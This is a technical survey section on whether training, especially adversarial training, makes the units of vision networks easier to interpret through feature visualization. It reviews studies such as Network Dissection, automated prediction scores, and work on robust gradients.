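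Random weights preserve information very well. Suppose an image has two pixels, and one unit computes x₁ + x₂ while another computes x₁ − x₂. If their activations are 1.0 and 0.4, the pixels must be 0.7 and 0.3. Almost any other pair of weight vectors would also let us recover the pixels, even if neither unit detected anything meaningful. A trained classifier can discard details that don't affect the class, which may be why the trained network gave worse reconstructions. The reconstruction experiment shows that a natural-looking picture is poor evidence of learning. It doesn't show what a random unit's visualization would look like or how well it would predict activations, because activation maximisation has no photograph to match.

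### When concepts appear

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured something closer to what a single unit detects. They collected images in which people or programs had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% across the whole collection. They then compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

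IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU (intersection over union) exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two equally large areas need to overlap by only about 8% to reach it. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Researchers followed the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, while the network learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Detectors for objects and their parts began to emerge after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or just over one pass through the 2.4 million training images. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so training must have produced these detectors.

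Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also followed individual units. One detected snowy mountains after only 2,446 steps. Two others first detected roads, and later cars and aeroplanes. These two may have first learned the surroundings in which the objects usually appear, but two units are too few to show a general pattern.

The training task also affects which detectors emerge. Among networks based on AlexNet, the one trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. Of the 117 that changed, all but 8 kept some similarity in shape, texture, colour or type of object. One changed from detecting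 white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A unit's earlier weights can therefore affect what it detects later, even when the new task gives it a different role.

The results suggest that training gives units more content that a good visualization could reveal, but they do not measure how well visualizations predict a unit's responses. The method identifies what a unit responds to at its highest activations on real images. A synthetic image generated for a car detector might still show no recognisable car, and the unit's weaker activations might depend on something other than cars.

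### Units and random mixtures of units

A different control preserves what the layer has learned and changes only the units. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. To check this, Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The 80% drop contrasted with earlier research, which had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random mixtures.

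A network's outputs don't determine how a hidden layer divides features among its units, but the rotation test shows that the division in a trained AlexNet is far from arbitrary. Something other than the loss on the outputs must favour this division, such as the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. This is encouraging for feature visualization, because one image could not easily depict a mixture of fifty unrelated features.

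Training doesn't guarantee this alignment, however. Batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling each layer's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the activations. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate even if the units of one are much easier to label.

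### Colour before training, classes after it

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, David Klindt and colleagues ran a prediction task with an untrained control. They compared the 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with clusters in the same layer. They grouped the photographs by their activations across the whole layer and treated a photograph's closeness to a group's centre as a unit's activation.

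The program that stood in for human participants compared two new photographs with the nine that most activated a unit or cluster, and selected whichever new one was more similar to any of the nine. The researchers tried three kinds of similarity: average colour, perceptual similarity computed by another network, and whether the photographs had the same class label. They also made the task harder by using photographs nearer the middle of the activation range.

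In the trained network, clusters were easier to predict than units by all three measures, but Klindt and colleagues found the same gap in a network with random weights. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had recently reported a similar result for a language model. The gap is therefore not evidence that training stores meaningful features in combinations of units, because the architecture and the structure of the data produce it without training.

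Training did change which kind of similarity worked. Colour predicted the untrained network's units and clusters well, while class labels worked better for the trained network. This fits the colour formula for a random unit. It also shows that a test can find predictable units before and after training even though they respond to quite different things. Using only one measure of similarity could have been misleading. With colour alone, training might have seemed to make units less predictable.

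Since the test used natural exemplars throughout, it measures prediction, but not prediction from feature visualizations.

### A score tracked through training

The automated score of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel makes it possible to follow this kind of prediction from the first step of training to the last. The formula that turns image similarities into a probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

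Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the values of the similarity difference s for the correct photograph and the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already rated, and report a value of 0.16. The printed formula could not give a probability above about 0.66, because the similarities are cosines, which limits Δ₊ − Δ₋ to at most 4. The reported scores go up to 0.99, so the calculation presumably divides by 0.16. With that division, if Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.05, the probability is about 0.90.

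The score tracks human accuracy closely enough to be useful here. When the score was averaged over each network's units, its correlation with human accuracy across the conditions of the 2023 study was 0.98. For units the researchers picked in advance as easy or hard, its correlation with the new participants' accuracy was 0.85.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed the score after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance. Its exemplars showed that many units depended strongly on colour, much as Klindt and colleagues had found. During the first epoch the average score rose steeply to about 0.93. Nearly all of this rise came from the later layers, and the early layers did not improve at first. The average score then declined over the rest of training while accuracy kept improving.

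Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors that are weakly linked to some classes, such as a detector for blue, which makes a fish more likely. They suggest that training later replaces these with more complex detectors that people find harder to recognise. The exemplars of units whose scores fell sharply after the second epoch fit this hypothesis.

The comparison of 835 finished networks gave a similar result. Their average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was about −0.5 (−0.50 in the text, −0.54 in the plot). Accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in average score between networks. Much of the difference seems to come from a subset of units with scores barely above 0.5, which some networks have and others mostly lack. The networks differ in architecture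 and training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show that learning to classify better lowers the score. The single ResNet-50 is better evidence for that because its architecture and data stayed fixed, though it is only one training run.

This seems at odds with Network Dissection, which found that networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for a new task, recognising human actions. But the two methods measure different things. A unit that responds to cars from the front, the side and the inside may match the concept "car" well, although its exemplars look less alike than those of a unit that responds to blue water. Training could easily make units match concepts better while making their exemplars look less alike. A single synthetic image would also represent the car unit less well, because it can show only some of the ways a car can look.

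The training curve also uses natural exemplars, although the score works for synthetic images too, where it correlates with human accuracy at 0.95 across trained networks. The decline after the first epoch is therefore only indirect evidence that synthetic images also become less helpful as training continues.

### What different trained networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied which features recur across a broader set of networks. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and calculated how similarly each model's second-to-last layer represented every pair of photographs. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension is a list of weights, one per photograph, so one dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things.

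Each dimension's score was its average agreement with one matched dimension in each of the other models, corrected for chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84, which is a practical upper limit. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near the bottom.

People looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each dimension. They found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. The most widely shared dimensions usually reflected kinds of object, sometimes together with visual appearance. Architecture did not explain which dimensions recurred, so training on natural images is a more likely source of the shared dimensions than any particular design.

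This is strong evidence that training adds shared, recognisable content. It is compatible with the finding that untrained units are predictable, because a unit can depend predictably on colour without matching any dimension of a trained model. Mahner and colleagues also measured recurrence in whole layers, not prediction of single units, and their raters looked at photographs instead of synthetic images.

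*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) compares five vision transformers with the same basic architecture but different training. The researchers made synthetic images to maximise the activation of randomly chosen neurons. In early layers, most of the images showed similar low-level patterns in all five networks. In later layers, the images differed between networks. Three networks seemed to prefer particular textures, while CLIP seemed to respond to recognisable things and DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes.

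Because the architecture was the same, the differences in later layers probably come from training. The similarity in early layers could come from the architecture, the visualization method, or all five training tasks needing the same simple patterns. A random transformer would help separate these explanations. Ramtoula and colleagues included one in another comparison, where they trained linear readouts on each layer's activations to solve two visual tasks. That comparison tests how much usable information a layer contains, which can differ greatly from what a viewer can learn from one unit's picture, as the reconstructions from random weights showed. Their descriptions of the images also rest on visual inspection, so they show that training changes the pictures but not that it makes them better guides to activations.

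### Measuring the effect directly

None of these measurements compares how well synthetic images predict the activations of trained and untrained units. That would require testing a trained and an untrained network, each with and without the visualizations. In the patch-covering task, synthetic images added seven points to people's accuracy on GoogLeNet. Training would probably account for most of that gain if the images added only one point for a copy with random weights, but there would be little reason to credit training if they added seven points there too.

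The condition without pictures matters for the random network too. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the input values doubles every activation, so a photograph with higher contrast may tend to activate many units more strongly. People could use contrast to guess which photographs activate a unit strongly without knowing anything about that unit.

The choice of photographs could decide the result. If the two options differ greatly in colour, an untrained network might do very well, and training could appear to make visualizations less informative. Pairs with the same average colour would remove that cue and test whether the visualization conveys anything about shapes or objects. Reporting both versions would be useful because some trained units partly detect colour.

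An automated judge would make the experiment practical. Computing the existing score for every unit of an average network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor when the images are natural exemplars. Synthetic images would take longer, because each one requires hundreds of passes through the network, but a random sample of units would be enough. Researchers would first need to check the judge's results against human judgments on untrained networks, since all the human data behind the score come from trained ones. They should also include snapshots from during training, because the ResNet-50's score peaked after one epoch, and comparing only the first and last networks would not have shown this.

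## Training that makes units smoother or more linear

So far, the training objective has been ordinary loss minimisation, sometimes with weight decay, but developers can change it. The impossibility theorems suggest that a visualization supports better guarantees if the unit's activation cannot change too steeply, or if the unit is close to affine and the search is regularised. Most of the evidence on whether training can make units smoother or closer to affine comes from adversarial training, which researchers developed to defend networks against attacks.

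### Training against the worst nearby image

An ordinary image classifier may change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training makes the network learn from such altered images. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is a change to the image x, ε is the largest permitted size of the change, and y is the correct label. This is called a minimax objective because it minimises a maximum. In practice, each training step first takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels to find a change that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The first part closely resembles activation maximisation, except that it must stay close to a training image.

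To keep this loss low, the network's output must not change much within a distance ε of any training image. For small ε, the inner maximum is approximately

ℓ(f(x), y) + ε‖∇ℓ‖

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on steepness.

This penalty can remove the influence of the initial weights. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, which started with weights (0, 2), took about 110,000 steps of ordinary training to bring its preferred input to (0.98, 0.20). Suppose the inner search can now move each training input by a distance of 0.5. At first, it moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.5), because only the second weight affects the output. The second pixel now pushes the output toward the wrong label, so gradient descent shrinks its weight. With the same step size, the preferred input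 reaches (0.98, 0.20) after about 80 steps.

The penalty can also determine which function training favours when several fit the data equally well, as x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ do in the first example. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the change (and we ignore the limits on pixel values), adversarial training with squared error and a small ε favours x₁ + x₂, because it has the smallest gradient of all the weighted sums that fit. If ε instead limits the largest change in any pixel, the penalty depends on |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 2 for both functions, so it doesn't favour either.

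Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks. Their objective is equivalent to adversarial training for the absolute error and similar to it for other losses. As the numbers of training inputs and hidden units grow, and ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, the network approaches the function that has the smallest combination of average gradient and complexity among those that minimise the expected loss. When ε limits the change in each pixel, this favours gradients that are zero for most pixels.

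Ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) doesn't make this selection, but the theorem assumes that the data cover the whole input space. Under that assumption, with the absolute error, the labels determine the best output everywhere except where both classes are equally likely. The theorem does not cover regions without data, where synthetic maxima usually lie.

### Visualizing a robust network without a prior

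Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks to withstand image changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3. The largest such change, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, alters each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. They used the full ImageNet and a simplified version with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

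Engstrom and colleagues then maximised the activation of individual units in the last hidden layer with 200 steps of gradient ascent, without a penalty, random transformations or post-processing. They started from both noise and photographs. With an ordinary network, the resulting images activated the unit strongly but usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. With the robust network, the same recognisable pattern appeared from different starts, such as stripes for one unit and red limbs for another. For two randomly chosen units, they showed that each unit's pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated it most.

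Engstrom and colleagues also visualized an ordinary VGG16, another convolutional network, with random shifts and rotations. Its images improved but remained much harder to recognise than the robust network's. They avoided such aids for the robust network because such aids obscure what comes from the network itself. They regard robustness as a prior too, because it makes the network ignore small changes that people also ignore. But this prior acts on the weights during training, so it changes the unit, and the picture can show the changed unit accurately.

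The result also depends less on the starting image, which reduces one source of error. But the picture still isn't enough for prediction. The two tilted ramps, for instance, share a single maximum, so we can't tell from it which ramp we have.

Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the activations of the last hidden layer, but did not measure how well people could predict activations. Only the robust network's reconstructions resembled the originals. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because He and colleagues got good reconstructions from networks with random weights.

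### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Activation maximisation follows a gradient at every step, so explaining why robust networks have recognisable gradients would partly explain their visualizations. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation that assumes photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. At each photograph, the gradient has a part along the surface, which leads to other plausible photographs, and a part pointing away from it, which mostly adds noise.

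Their first theorem says that for very small random noise,

(mean squared change from off-surface noise) / (mean squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 1 away from it, the off-surface part accounts for 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the unit's response to noise. A network that barely responds to static must therefore have gradients that run along the surface. This conclusion nearly restates the premise, because the proof only approximates f by a straight line near the photograph. The claim that robust training makes networks insensitive to static is more interesting.

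Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this happens because penalties on steepness apply equally in all directions, but only reducing steepness along the surface makes it harder to tell classes apart. They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier leaves out any part of the image that is independent of the class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same kinds of places.

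To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust objectives, varying the strength of each. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compressed each image to 128 numbers and reconstructed it. Networks with little or no robust training reacted more to random changes away from the surface than to changes along it. As robust training got stronger, sensitivity to changes away from the surface fell, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. Eventually sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

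Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful the gradients looked by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so more robustness is not always better for visualization. They computed the similarity with another neural network instead of asking people, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this insensitivity.

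*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites this explanation as a reason to use robust networks when generating counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. But the theorem describes gradients at photographs, whereas activation maximisation usually starts from noise and may never come near the surface.

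*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives another reason to trust the gradients of robust classifiers. It cites Srinivas and François Fleuret, who showed that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. It argues that this is harder to do with robust classifiers because the adversarial loss depends on the gradients.

That argument works for the gradients of the class probabilities, but not for those of the class scores. Adding the same amount to all the class scores of an image doesn't change the probabilities, even when the image is perturbed, so the adversarial loss stays the same. Researchers usually visualize an output by maximising a single class score, and adversarial training therefore doesn't determine the gradient of that score.

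### How far the smoothness reaches

The Lipschitz theorem requires a tight limit on steepness across the whole input space. Suppose that a network is trained with a per-pixel limit of ε = 4/255, and that no change within that limit, to any image, alters a unit's activation by more than a tenth of its range. The two ramps would still satisfy this condition whenever the extremes are at least 0.31 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel. Even if the extremes were 1 apart, the greatest possible distance, ruling out the ramps would require that no such change alter the activation by more than about 3% of its range.

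Adversarial training also enforces smoothness only near the training images, and imperfectly even there. The robust ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues classified 57.90% of test images correctly, but only 35.16% when an attack could change them, so the attack reversed about two fifths of the correct answers. Adversarial training constrains hidden units even less directly, because a unit can respond steeply to small changes in the image as long as later layers cancel the effect on the output.

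Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at what happens far from the data. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. After collecting many such images, they calculated the effective number of dimensions in which the images varied:

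d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the main directions of variation. Four equal variances give d = 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. The images that an ordinary network classified confidently varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, this number tended to be lower for more robust networks, but even for the most robust ones it was still far higher than for photographs. The generated images started to match human perception only in the few classes with the fewest dimensions.

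Part of this variety probably comes from the starting noise. The search stopped as soon as it reached 90% confidence, and a longer search might have removed more of the noise. The threshold was also unusually high for robust networks, which typically have 60 to 70% confidence in photographs that they classify correctly. The result is compatible with the consistent patterns that Engstrom and colleagues found, since two images can both show stripes and still differ in thousands of other ways. But it means that any single picture is one of a very large set of images that produce the same answer.

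Geirhos and colleagues report more encouraging results for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit of 4/255. Visualizations and natural images produced more similar ranges of activations in this network than in an ordinary ResNet-50. Certain photographs activated some units slightly more than the visualizations did.

A predictor who knows the maximum would then have to extrapolate less to reach ordinary photographs. However, if a photograph activates a unit more than its visualization does, the search has missed the maximum, so the ranges may have moved closer partly because the search worked less well on the robust network. Görgün and colleagues also measured considerable overlap in an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust network's visualizations still looked quite unlike photographs, and a classifier trained to recognise Inception-V1's visualizations could tell them apart from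 photographs with 99.19% accuracy.

### Do straighter gradients make units easier to predict?

If affine units are the easiest to recover from a visualization, units closer to affine might also be easier for people to predict. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of an ordinary Inception-V1, using the human accuracy data that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected for those units.

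For each unit, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran 512 steps of feature visualization from each. They measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. An affine unit has the same gradient everywhere, so without random transformations every angle would be zero. They averaged the angles over the 20 photographs and compared the averages with human accuracy.

Over the first two steps of the path, the rank correlation between how much a unit's gradient turned and human accuracy was −0.36 (p = 0.001), so people did better on units whose gradients turned less. The correlation weakened as the researchers included more steps. They also tried a global measure, the path's distance from a straight line between the starting photograph and the final image, divided by the length of that line. It had almost no correlation with human accuracy (0.02, p = 0.86).

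Geirhos and colleagues call this "very preliminary evidence" because the global measure did not predict accuracy and they could not explain why only the early steps did. Trying many path lengths also increases the chance that one will show a strong correlation. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and all the units came from one network. If the researchers used the standard random shifts and rotations, these would also have turned the gradients, so the angles may partly measure how well a unit tolerates such changes.

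The angle is also an incomplete measure of linearity because it leaves out the gradient's length. Between their extremes, both tilted ramps have gradients that always point the same way, so their angles are zero. Yet their values at the midpoint differ by nearly as much as two functions' values can. A better measure would also depend on whether the slope stays constant along the path, and whether it is similar at ordinary photographs that activate the unit only moderately.

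Geirhos and colleagues suggest enforcing linearity through the training objective or the architecture, then testing whether people find the units easier to predict. This would be much more informative than the correlation because it would change linearity directly. In related work, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) compares ordinary and adversarial training in deep linearly gated networks, an architecture meant to be easier to interpret. It examines the networks' internal structure, such as how their dividing boundaries align and which gates open, but doesn't test how well people predict activations from synthetic images.

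### Recognisable pictures and accurate predictions

The best direct evidence that robust training helps people make predictions is still the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which synthetic images were more helpful for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. This fits the theory, but the comparison included only one robust network and used photographs that produced extreme activations.

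A recognisable visualization may not show how a unit responds to images that activate it only partly. Suppose a robust unit's visualization is full of stripes. The unit's activation might rise steadily with the striped area, or stay low until stripes cover half the image and then climb. Units of either kind could be smooth enough to resist small changes to the pixels, and they would have the same visualization, but they would respond quite differently to a photograph with stripes on a quarter of its area.

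Robust training may also change how networks divide features among units. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that robust networks represent fewer features, with less overlap between them. If so, fewer units might be mixtures like h₁ + h₂, which responds to fur and wheels. In the paper's own experiment, the language model GPT-2 Small used 26% fewer features for the task under study after adversarial training, as counted by a sparse autoencoder. But the part of the network needed to reproduce its behaviour with 70% faithfulness to the full network was larger than the ordinary model's. It was about the same size at 85%, and clearly smaller only at 90% and 95%. Simpler features therefore don't necessarily make the whole computation easier to explain.

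The benefits may also depend on the kind of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image features more interpretable, but that robust features in other kinds of data need not match patterns people can perceive. People barely notice small changes to pixels, so developers can train image networks to ignore them. It is less obvious which changes a network should ignore in other data, such as a table of medical measurements.

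Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues was 18 points less accurate than an ordinary one (57.90% against 76.13%). The gap was smaller on the nine-class version (92.39% against 98.01%). The robust ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues examined reached 63.9% on ImageNet. These are older networks, and the loss of accuracy depends on ε and the training method. If a developer deploys the more accurate ordinary network, visualizations of a robust version may be a poor guide to it, because adversarial training changes the features that the units detect.
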